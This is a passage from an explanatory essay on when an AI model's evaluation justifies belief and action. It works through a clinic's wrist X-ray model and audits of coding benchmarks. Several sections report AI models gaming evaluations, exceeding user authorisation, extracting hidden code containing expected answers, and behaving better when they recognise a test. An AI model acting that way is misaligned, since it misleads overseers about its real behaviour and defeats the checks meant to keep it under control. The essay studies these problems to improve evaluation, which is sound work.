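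Complementarity also seems uncommon. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies. People using AI often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. On prediction tasks, they did worse on average than the better of the two. The analysis predates today's models, but stronger models may make complementarity even rarer, since they leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

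To show complementarity, the clinic would have to record the doctor's reading before she sees the model's label, the label itself, her final reading and the result of a follow-up scan. Carla's test recorded only the label and the scan, so it can't show whether the doctors' final readings are more or less accurate than the model's labels. The gain in accuracy should also be large enough to matter and should last as patients change, doctors gain experience and the developer updates the model. Even then, a doctor can't tell from the record whether today's flag is one of the mistakes.

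The gain must also be worth its cost, for which Ferrario and colleagues give a formula:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement the clinic will accept per unit of cost. In the table, the doctor using the model makes 20 fewer mistakes than the model alone. If this takes 25 hours of her time, she prevents 0.8 mistakes per hour. A clinic that requires at least 0.5 per hour will consider this worthwhile, but one that requires at least 1 won't. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to state and defend the value they choose, because the same record can count as a success at one clinic and a failure at another.

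## What can an evaluation justify a deployer in believing?

The clinic can test the model alone or the doctor and model together, but either way it tests them on a limited number of patients. Carla's model labelled 285 of 300 X-rays correctly, but the director wants to know about the patients who will come in next year. Drawing conclusions about those patients from the test results takes some statistics and several assumptions that statistics can't supply.

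### How much 300 X-rays can show

Suppose first that the model had made no mistakes in the test. This wouldn't show that it never makes any, because a model that misreads 1 X-ray in 200 would still get 300 right in a row about 22% of the time. In general, a model with error rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out which error rates a clean record makes implausible, Carla can work out which p would give the record only a 5% chance:

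1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a deployer tests a model on 300 cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need 3,000 cases with no errors.

A report of zero failures means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI tested whether language models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what their users had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. Either rate would be a large improvement on 48%, but even at 0.3%, a model that took on 10,000 such tasks would exceed its authorisation about 30 times.

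Carla's model did make mistakes, 15 of them. A standard way to find the plausible error rates is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every rate r that satisfies

|15/300 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/300)

This gives an interval of 3.1% to 8.1%. The interval is much wider for missed fractures, the mistakes that worry doctors most. If 60 of the 300 X-rays show a fracture and the model missed 3 of them, its miss rate lies between about 1.7% and 13.7%. Among the 200 patients in 1,000 who have a fracture, it might miss from 3 to 27. If 57 of the 69 flags in the test were right, the 83% that the doctors have been using is the best estimate of the share of correct flags, but the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 90%.

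The calculation treats the cases as independent. If Carla had taken several pictures of each wrist, she would have had 300 pictures but far fewer than 300 independent cases, and the true intervals would be wider.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, stress that statistical guarantees of this kind hold only before anyone draws the sample. About 1 sample in 20 is unusual enough that its interval misses the true rate, and Carla can't tell whether hers is one of them. A reliabilist should still be able to call her belief about the error rate justified, since it comes from a process that is right 95% of the time. A Bayesian who started out treating every error rate as equally likely would reach nearly the same figures, since 300 cases without an error would make her 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

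Carla also has to avoid using the same X-rays to choose a model and to measure it. Suppose the developer sends her 20 versions, each with a long-run error rate of 5%. On average, the luckiest will make only eight or nine mistakes on 300 X-rays, so if she installs that one and reports its score, she will report an error rate of about 3%. Developers try to avoid this by keeping test data separate from the data they use to pick a model, and Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set is good for only one use. Carla could choose with 150 X-rays and test with the other 150, but she would choose less reliably and get a wider interval.

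### From the test to the clinic

The intervals allow for bad luck in the sample and nothing else. To apply the result to next year's patients, the director has to assume that:

1. the X-rays in the test are like the ones the model will read;
2. the clinic will use the same version of the model, set up in the same way;
3. the follow-up scans gave the right answers;
4. the test measured the ability that the clinic needs;
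5. the model had no access to the answers;
6. the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

The tested X-rays can be a poor guide to later ones because of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several causes, such as a hospital changing its records software, wealthier people moving into the area, or a celebrity's illness sending many more people to the doctor. At the clinic, a footballer's broken wrist might bring in many worried people with sprains, so that only 5% of patients have a fracture instead of 20%. Of 2,000 patients, the model would then correctly flag 95 of the 100 with a fracture and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 without one. Half of its flags would be wrong, even though its error rates hadn't changed.

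Carla can correct for this if she notices that fractures have become rarer. A new scanner would be harder to deal with, because it could change the error rates themselves. The model's arrival can also cause a shift, because doctors may start using it only for X-rays that puzzle them, which would be harder to read than the ones she tested. There are techniques for predicting such shifts, but according to Grote and colleagues, researchers have proved that they work only under stylised conditions. In practice, making a model robust is mostly trial and error.

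Developers often respond to dataset shift by updating the model. After such an update, Carla's 300 labels come from a model the clinic no longer has. Hatherley notes that new training data can lower a model's accuracy, and that presenting the data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Two patients with identical symptoms and histories might therefore get different diagnoses, one before the update and one after it, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Two hospitals that update their copies separately might also give such patients different diagnoses on the same day. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour.

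An update that makes a model more accurate can still make the people using it less accurate for a while. Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 X-rays, 45 of them on X-rays from an old scanner, and the doctors have learned to check those carefully. If they catch all 45, only 5 mistakes go uncaught. The new version makes 40 mistakes, but only 10 are on X-rays from the old scanner. Until the doctors change their routine, 30 go uncaught. Hatherley cites research in which the accuracy of people working with a model fell sharply after an update and recovered as they learned how the new version behaved.

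### Benchmarks need testing too

Few deployers do what Carla did. Many rely on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviews about 100 studies of the faults in benchmarks, which include biased data, poor documentation and developers gaming the results. Benchmarks also often lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that people who build a benchmark for language models define that ability, measure only that, and argue that the benchmark does measure it.

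Programming benchmarks show how hard this is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up a benchmark it had published in 2024. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. Three engineers had checked each problem before publication. Yet when OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. Others tested for features that the description left out. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of the 500 problems were faulty.

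OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true figure could be higher.

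Over eight months, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, which is quite possible because some of the hidden tests accept incomplete fixes. Its success rate on the sound tasks could then be anything from 72% to 100%, and testing it on more tasks with the same faults wouldn't narrow the range.

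Leaked answers can inflate a score even when the tasks are sound. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task after GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID. Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from each project's version history.

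These audits are undercutting defeaters for anyone who believed the scores. A company that chose a model for programming in June 2026 based on its SWE-bench Pro score may well have been justified in believing it was the best, since OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. After July, the company needed another reason to believe this, even if it was true.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the proof about model judges, likewise thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

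### One model, several scores

Even with a sound set of tasks, an evaluation's result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating and normally counts it as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, while excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

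The arithmetic behind all three figures is correct. Someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed has reason to count cheating as failure. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so counting cheating as failure may understate what it can do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Under White's reliability principle, someone who has considered the matter and agrees with METR isn't justified in believing the 11.3-hour figure.

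METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With that harness, the model's best score was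 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. The official harness had discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI prefers evaluations with both settings enabled because its products use them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness as well, because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies.

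Both are reasonable, as long as nobody mixes the results. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. To know how well a model will work for her, a deployer needs a score from the setup she will use.

### Models that recognise a test

It is fairly safe to assume that the clinic's X-ray model behaves the same in testing as in use. The assumption is much riskier for language models, which can detect from their instructions that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

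*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an early measurement of how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut on a task in 34% of runs. With one extra line at the top identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and this comparison covers only one task. But if the result holds more widely, a test that a model can recognise could understate the model's rate of cheating nearly fivefold.

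Developers' own tests face the same difficulty. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of another model, Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's findings for the effect. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

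Cheating rates also vary with the choice of tasks. For Opus 5.5, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a rate of 11% on a benchmark called CheatBench. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 4.1% on 25 scenarios by the company Gray Swan, and the rate on peralice's own benchmark is about 30%. All three could be accurate, because a cheating rate applies only to a particular set of tasks, just as the clinic's model has different accuracies for flags and clearances. The Gray Swan test gives a company no reason to believe that the model will cheat as rarely on the company's own tasks, though a company that reads only the 4.1% could easily believe it.

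### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose that all six assumptions hold and the director is justified in believing that the model is reliable. Vandenburgh argues that the director still may not be able to know from the model's output whether a given wrist is broken. Weiner's woman with the stopped watch was justified in believing that it was six o'clock, but even if it had been six, she wouldn't have known it, because she would have been right by luck. Suppose, similarly, that the Covid hospital's model is reliable after all, although it relies partly on the space above patients' shoulders. A doctor who believes one of its correct diagnoses may be right only because of how the patient was standing.

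Vandenburgh makes this idea more precise with the safety condition on knowledge. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it would still be true in similar situations where she would form it. One way to look for unsafe beliefs is to alter the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' X-rays, and their model did worse on these images. A test like Carla's can't reveal this weakness, because no real patient produces such an X-ray.

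A model can meet the condition even if some possible tricks would fool it, just as people can know that they are looking at a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule. In Vandenburgh's view, such errors matter only if they are likely where people use the model. He imagines a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

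A reliabilist can explain the second hospital without mentioning knowledge. If it has 100 patients with each disease and the detector labels them all "Covid", half of its diagnoses are wrong, so it isn't reliable there. The two standards give different results when a model uses an irrelevant feature that keeps working, as when it identifies gulls by the water behind them. As long as gulls stay near water, the model's users get true beliefs, and it is hard to see what they lose in practice. But they seldom have good reason to think the background will stay the same. Testing the model on altered pictures is therefore worthwhile on either view, because it shows which changes would make the model unreliable.

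Safety may also be too strict a requirement for the clinic's model. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as similar enough to matter when its probability is above some threshold. After a flag, the probability of a false alarm is 17%. If that is above the threshold, no flag can give a doctor knowledge of a fracture, even if the model responds only to the bone. A clearance might give a doctor knowledge that there is no fracture, because it is wrong only about 1% of the time. The director could still know something about the flags as a group, such as that most of them are right.

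### Testing models as researchers test drugs

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better with them. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that people could treat opaque models the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski describe such a trial in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, in which researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women at breast screening to have their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and readers in the AI group had far less work.

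Unlike Carla's test, a trial like this compares two ways of working, including what the readers do with the AI's output. Grote and colleagues think researchers would ideally run such trials to find out whether a model helps doctors make more reliable decisions. They also report Genin and Grote's argument that, compared with drug trials, trials of models raise methodological problems that may undermine the results.

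Ratti and Zuchowski doubt that London's comparison proves as much as it seems to. Drugs and models are both opaque, and medicine and machine learning both rely on statistical associations more than on theory. But these features don't explain why trials work for drugs. Researchers learned from experience that they do, and experience may show otherwise for models. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat drug testing as a source of ideas for testing models, not as a procedure to copy step by step.

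Drug research establishes at what dose, for which patients and with which other treatments a molecule works, and where the benefit stops, not just whether it works. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a drug's reliability under those conditions from the reliability of using it somewhere new, which a doctor has to judge by comparing her patient with the patients in the trial. For a model, the conditions would include its intended users, the hardware, the source and quality of the images, and the measure of performance. A clinic without this information can't tell whether excellent results elsewhere apply to it.

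Updates weaken the comparison with drugs. A molecule stays the same for as long as a company sells it, but a developer can change a model several times in the two years that the breast-screening trial needed to produce its first results. Hospitals could keep using the version that researchers tested and accept dataset shift, or they could adopt the new version and look for separate evidence that it is as good. Drug regulators require similar evidence from companies that change a medicine's formula, but a small change to a model's training data can have unexpected effects.

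### A claim with limits

Carla's test supports a claim about a specific use, population, version and period, such as "Between January and June, version 4 of the model mislabelled about 3% to 8% of adults' wrist X-rays at this clinic." The director can be justified in believing this, and in expecting a similar error rate in July. "The model is 95% accurate" omits the details the director needs in order to judge when to stop believing it.

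| Part of the claim | What would take the clinic outside it | What Carla can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use: labelling wrist fractures | Doctors start using the model for hips | Test it on hips |
| Population: the clinic's adult patients | Children arrive, or fractures become rarer | Test it on children, or recalculate what a flag is worth |
| Version: 4, with the present settings | The developer updates the model | Test the new version before anyone relies on it |
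| Period: January to June | Gradual changes that nobody has noticed | Keep comparing a few labels with scans |

The director needs some justification for the assumptions behind the claim, though not proof, and Carla can provide it fairly easily. She can draw the X-rays at random from the clinic's recent patients. If she uses only X-rays taken after the developer finished training version 4, the answers can't have been in the training data. She can also ask two radiologists to read each follow-up scan separately and look into the cases where they disagree.

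This is why a small local test can be more useful to the clinic than a large public one. A benchmark of 100,000 X-rays from other hospitals might put the model's error rate between 4.9% and 5.1%. Carla's interval is 20 times as wide, but it estimates the error rate for the clinic's own patients.

Her evidence also has to be about the version of the model in use. If she compares 25 labels a month with scans, she will have another 300 after a year. But if version 5 arrives in August, most of her evidence will be about earlier versions. Even if all 25 of that month's labels are right, an error rate of 11% will be possible, so she will need a larger sample before the doctors go back to relying on the flags.

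## Who must hold the justification, and how strong must it be before acting?

Most of the doctors who read the model's labels will never test it. Suppose Ana wonders whether the model is reliable and asks Carla, who says, "I tried it on 300 of our own X-rays and it got 95% right." Ana now believes it is reliable because Carla told her. Whether Ana is justified depends on when people may believe what others tell them, which philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century.

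### Taking Carla's word for it

David Hume argued in 1748 that we have reason to believe witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers who side with Hume require a hearer to have evidence that the speaker is reliable, which is the prior-justification requirement applied to people. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another. Those who side with Reid hold that a hearer may trust a speaker unless she has reason for doubt.

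Reid's side can point out that children learn most of what they know from adults, long before they can check whether those adults are reliable. Few adults have checked their maps or their own date of birth, and anything they checked them against would also have come from other people. Hume's side answers that default trust is too easily granted. A hearer who needs no evidence may believe a swindler as readily as an honest colleague, as long as the swindler shows no sign of dishonesty.

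In Ana's case the two sides agree. Nothing suggests that Carla is wrong, which is enough for Reid. Hume requires evidence about Carla, and Ana has plenty, because she has worked with Carla for years and often seen her turn out to be right. None of that evidence comes from the model, so Ana also meets the prior-justification requirement, and White's reliability principle doesn't count against her.

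Ana's justification is weaker than Carla's, though, because Carla might have misremembered the figure or meant another version. Suppose Ana is 95% confident that Carla's report is accurate, and would expect the model to be right only half the time if it isn't. She should then expect a reliability of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93, and a flag should make her 76% confident of a fracture instead of 83%.

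### Is the model a speaker too?

If the model counts as a speaker, a follower of Reid might let Ana believe its labels by default, and then she wouldn't need Carla. The word "fracture" on a screen looks like a statement, and a chatbot that writes a paragraph about the break looks even more like a speaker. But Reid's argument for default trust relies on people's shared inclination to tell the truth, which models lack. Whether a given model mostly produces true sentences depends on how its developer trained it, and Ana needs evidence to find that out.

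Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists rely on deep learning differently from how they rely on either instruments or experts. He accepts that this reliance can be justified and asks what justifies it.

He starts with instruments that work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through an electrified gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons until the device can detect the charge. If the voltage is high enough, the charge has to form. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could adequately explain how lenses bend light. At the clinic, a physical process connects the bone with the picture, but the model gets from the picture to the label using a function it learned from examples.

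Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure. Scientists write the procedure from principles they know, so they can say when it applies and when it will fail. With a deep learning model, they know the arithmetic but not which principles, if any, it implements.

According to Duede, an expert's reliability depends on her having good reasons for what she claims and on her being trustworthy. He cites the view that trusting someone involves believing that she has your interests at heart, which makes no sense for a model. He concludes that something new justifies reliance on deep learning, and that philosophers of science still have to work out what it is.

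Duede argues that a good track record is not enough to justify relying on a model, because developers can train many models that score equally well in testing but behave very differently in use, and because real data can contain more outliers than a test suggests. People can't tell what a model has learned, so they can't predict where it will fail.

This objection is stronger against a developer's test than against Carla's, because she tested the model on the clinic's own patients. Her test could still miss rare cases. Suppose 1 X-ray in 1,000 shows a bone disease that the model always misreads. There is a 74% chance that none of Carla's 300 X-rays shows the disease. But those cases would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's error rate, so she could still be justified in thinking that it is right about 95% of the time, though not that it is safe for every patient.

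The clinic's model therefore seems closer to an instrument than to a speaker, though nobody can work out its limits from theory. Galileo's telescope also had limits that he had to find by trying it out. The default trust that Reid gives to people doesn't extend to the model. Ana can take Carla's word without testing Carla, but she needs something like Carla's word that the model is reliable before she relies on its outputs.

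### What Ana needs to know

Ana needs to know that someone tested the model, who tested it, and for what use, but she doesn't need to understand Carla's statistics. If nobody tested it, the clinic may have bought it based on a brochure. If the developer's sales team did the testing, they had a reason to choose easy pictures. And if Carla tested it on adults' wrists, Ana has learned little about how well it works on children's hips.

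Her information can also go out of date. In an example from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), an AI agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. Alglave and Cousot therefore separate the reliability of a claim from the justification for a step that uses it. That justification also requires current evidence and the authority to take the step. Similarly, Carla's result for version 4 doesn't give Ana a reason to rely on version 5, and Ana won't notice this if she knows only that "Carla tested it".

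How Ana learns that the model is reliable also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) compares approvals with reasons that others can check. An approval can become less reliable each time someone passes it on. Suppose Carla tells the director, the director tells the head nurse, and the head nurse tells Ana that the model is fine. If each of the three is right 95% of the time, and a single mistake leaves Ana with a model that is no better than a coin toss, a flag should make her only 66% confident of a fracture. A reason that she can check herself doesn't weaken in this way, provided nobody has tampered with the record.

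Carla could pin up a note beside the screen: "Version 4, adults' wrists, 300 of our X-rays, 15 wrong, 3 of 60 fractures missed. Not valid for other versions." Ana can compare the version number with the one on the screen, however many people handled the note. She still has to take Carla's word for the 15. Lumbroso allows for this by distinguishing reasons that someone can read, reasons that she can challenge and reasons that she can verify. (His own examples come mostly from his software projects, and he presents them as illustrations.)

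### Does people's trust follow a model's accuracy?

The discussion so far has been about what Ana ought to do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured what people actually do when an assistant keeps being right or keeps being wrong.

Their participants were psychology students, who first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, true or false. For some students it argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions, for others to two of them or none. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student. This is how often the students came round to its answer:

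| Experiment | Model right on the first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students learn the right answer after each question (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: they don't learn it (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: they learn it | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: they don't learn it | 38% | not tested | 48% |

About half of the 420 students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and they are not included in the table. This experiment was a harder test of persuasion because the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a false answer. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

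With feedback, the students' trust followed the model's record, but not closely enough. Someone who starts by treating every reliability as equally likely, and knows only that an adviser has been wrong four times out of four, should expect it to be right 1 time in 6, and would do better to believe the opposite of what it recommends. Yet after four wrong answers, 61% of the students in the first experiment still adopted the model's next one. They had been unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, but that doesn't account for the rest. Without feedback, the record had no detectable effect on what students did on the fifth question.

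The students didn't wait for evidence that the model was reliable either. Their trust started high and fell only when they found out about mistakes. Reid described people as credulous by nature, and the students seem to have been credulous toward a chatbot too. In a fourth experiment, participants followed the model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Doctors may do better than students did with physics puzzles. When students discussed their first question, which they had answered confidently, the model persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for a wrong one. So people who feel sure of the subject resist false claims somewhat better. The clinic's model also isn't used to persuade anyone.

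The finding about feedback still poses a problem for the clinic, because doctors get feedback mostly on flags. When the model flags a patient, a follow-up scan shows the doctor whether the flag was right. A cleared patient goes home, and if her wrist is broken, the doctor may never find out. Doctors could therefore learn within weeks to be careful with flags but keep trusting clearances, however many fractures the model missed. Carla can prevent this by scanning a sample of cleared patients and showing the doctors the results.

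Adding explanations to the labels may not help. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct. In later work with language models, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency.

Accuracy figures may matter more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people's trust in a model depended much more on its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed themselves than on the confidence score attached to each prediction. The numbers on Carla's note could therefore affect how much the doctors trust the model, and separate figures for flags (83%) and clearances (99%) would help them more than an overall 95%.

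The same review describes a 2022 finding that people can make more accurate decisions when a model's displayed confidence is higher than it should be. A clinic whose doctors trust a good model too little might therefore be tempted to exaggerate the model's confidence. A process reliabilist could count the resulting beliefs as justified, as long as enough of them were true. But the doctors would lose their reason for those beliefs as soon as they learned that the confidence figures had been exaggerated.

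### Believing a flag and acting on it

Even if Ana is now justified in believing a flag, she may not be justified in treating the patient because of it. Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, summarises an argument by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. They accept computational reliabilism, and so think that a reliable algorithm can justify a physician's belief, but they deny that this justifies her in acting. In their view, the output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a diagnosis or treatment, and she should interpret it in light of what she knows about the patient.

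Ganapini sees two ways in which the justification needed to act on an output may differ from that needed to believe it. Acting may require a stronger justification because more is at stake, or it may require something of a different kind, such as assurance that the algorithm is fair.

On either reading, a doctor's review improves the decision only if she adds something to the model's output. She may know that the patient broke the same wrist last year, or that he takes a drug that makes surgery dangerous, and the X-ray won't show either. But if she has only the same X-ray and reads it less accurately than the model does, her review can make the decision worse. Durán and Jongsma's "rarely" is convincing for treatment, where the patient's history matters a great deal, but less so for the question of whether the bone is broken.

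*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that acting requires a different kind of justification. It says that people who adopt machine learning are in practice reliabilists, since they accept outputs they can't explain because the outputs are usually right. But it argues that when a model's use has moral consequences, reliability alone doesn't justify deploying it. The deployer also needs sound human processes around the outputs, which it calls a "moral 'wrapper'".

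Suppose that 40 of the 200 patients with a fracture are over 75, and that 8 of the model's 10 misses are among them. The model then misses 20% of their fractures and only about 1% of everyone else's. Nearly 99% of its clearances are still right, so a doctor who believes them is usually correct, but patients over 75 suffer most of the harm. This is partly a problem of reliability, because separate figures for older patients would show that a clearance is less reliable for them. But even if the miss rates were equal, the clinic would have to decide whether patients may refuse the model, who is accountable to a patient whose fracture it missed, and how that patient can get a second opinion. The wrapper would need to contain processes of this sort.

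### Sending a cleared patient home

Stronger justification for action can be given a precise meaning once we know the costs. Suppose that a missed fracture is 50 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and that a follow-up which finds a fracture is worth having and counts as no cost. Let q be the chance that a cleared patient has a fracture. Measured in needless follow-ups:

- sending her home has an expected cost of 50q;
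- following her up has an expected cost of 1 − q.

Sending her home is better when 50q is less than 1 − q, which means q is below 1/51, or about 2%.

At the model's true rates, 10 of the 770 cleared patients have a fracture, so q is 1.3% and sending one of them home costs 0.65 of a follow-up. But Carla doesn't know the true rates. Her test found 3 misses in 60 fractures, which is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 1.7% to 13.7%. If we vary the miss rate and leave everything else alone, we get:

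| Miss rate | Chance that a cleared patient has a fracture | Expected cost of sending her home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (bottom of Carla's interval) | 0.4% | 0.2 | Send home |
| 5% (her estimate) | 1.3% | 0.65 | Send home |
| 7.6% | 2.0% | 0.98 | Equal |
| 13.7% (top of her interval) | 3.5% | 1.7 | Follow up |

In every row a cleared bone is at least 96% likely to be whole, so on most views a doctor who knew the figures could justifiably believe that it is. But what she should do changes halfway down the table, so Carla's test is not precise enough to settle how to act, even though it is precise enough to support the belief.

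The director still has to act on Monday morning. She could average over the possible miss rates. If she started out treating them all as equally likely, she should now expect a miss rate of about 6.5%. Per 1,000 patients, sending the cleared ones home would then do harm equivalent to 645 follow-ups, while scanning them all would lead to 760 needless follow-ups, so sending them home is slightly better on average. But there is a 31% chance that the true miss rate is above 7.6%, in which case sending them home is the wrong policy. If the rate is as high as 13.7%, the clinic would do harm equivalent to 1,370 follow-ups per 1,000 patients to avoid 760 needless ones.

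A better option for her is to follow up every cleared patient for a while. At the true rates, this is worse for the clinic than sending them home, by the equivalent of 260 follow-ups per 1,000 patients, but the scans show how many fractures the model misses. If it keeps missing 5%, the top of the interval will fall to 7.6% after about 400 fractures, which means seeing about 2,000 patients. She can then start sending cleared patients home with much less risk that the policy is wrong.

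People can reasonably disagree about the figure of 50, which doesn't come from the test. If a missed hip fracture in an elderly patient is 100 times as bad as a needless scan, the expected harm of sending a cleared patient home is 1.3 times that of a needless scan, even at the true rates. No further testing of this model would then make sending the patient home the better choice.

The calculation also shows which actions need the model to be reliable. Since 20% of the patients have a fracture, the expected harm without the model is 10 for sending a patient home and 0.8 for following one up. So Ben, who has no evidence about the model, can follow up a flagged patient without relying on the flag, but he can't send anyone home because of a clearance. Doctors rely on a flag only if it leads them to do something more drastic than a scan. Suppose a needless operation is 20 times as bad as scanning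 first. Since 17% of flags are wrong, operating at once is on average about 3.5 times as bad as scanning first, so the surgeon should scan first even if she is justified in believing that the bone is broken.

### What rules demand before use

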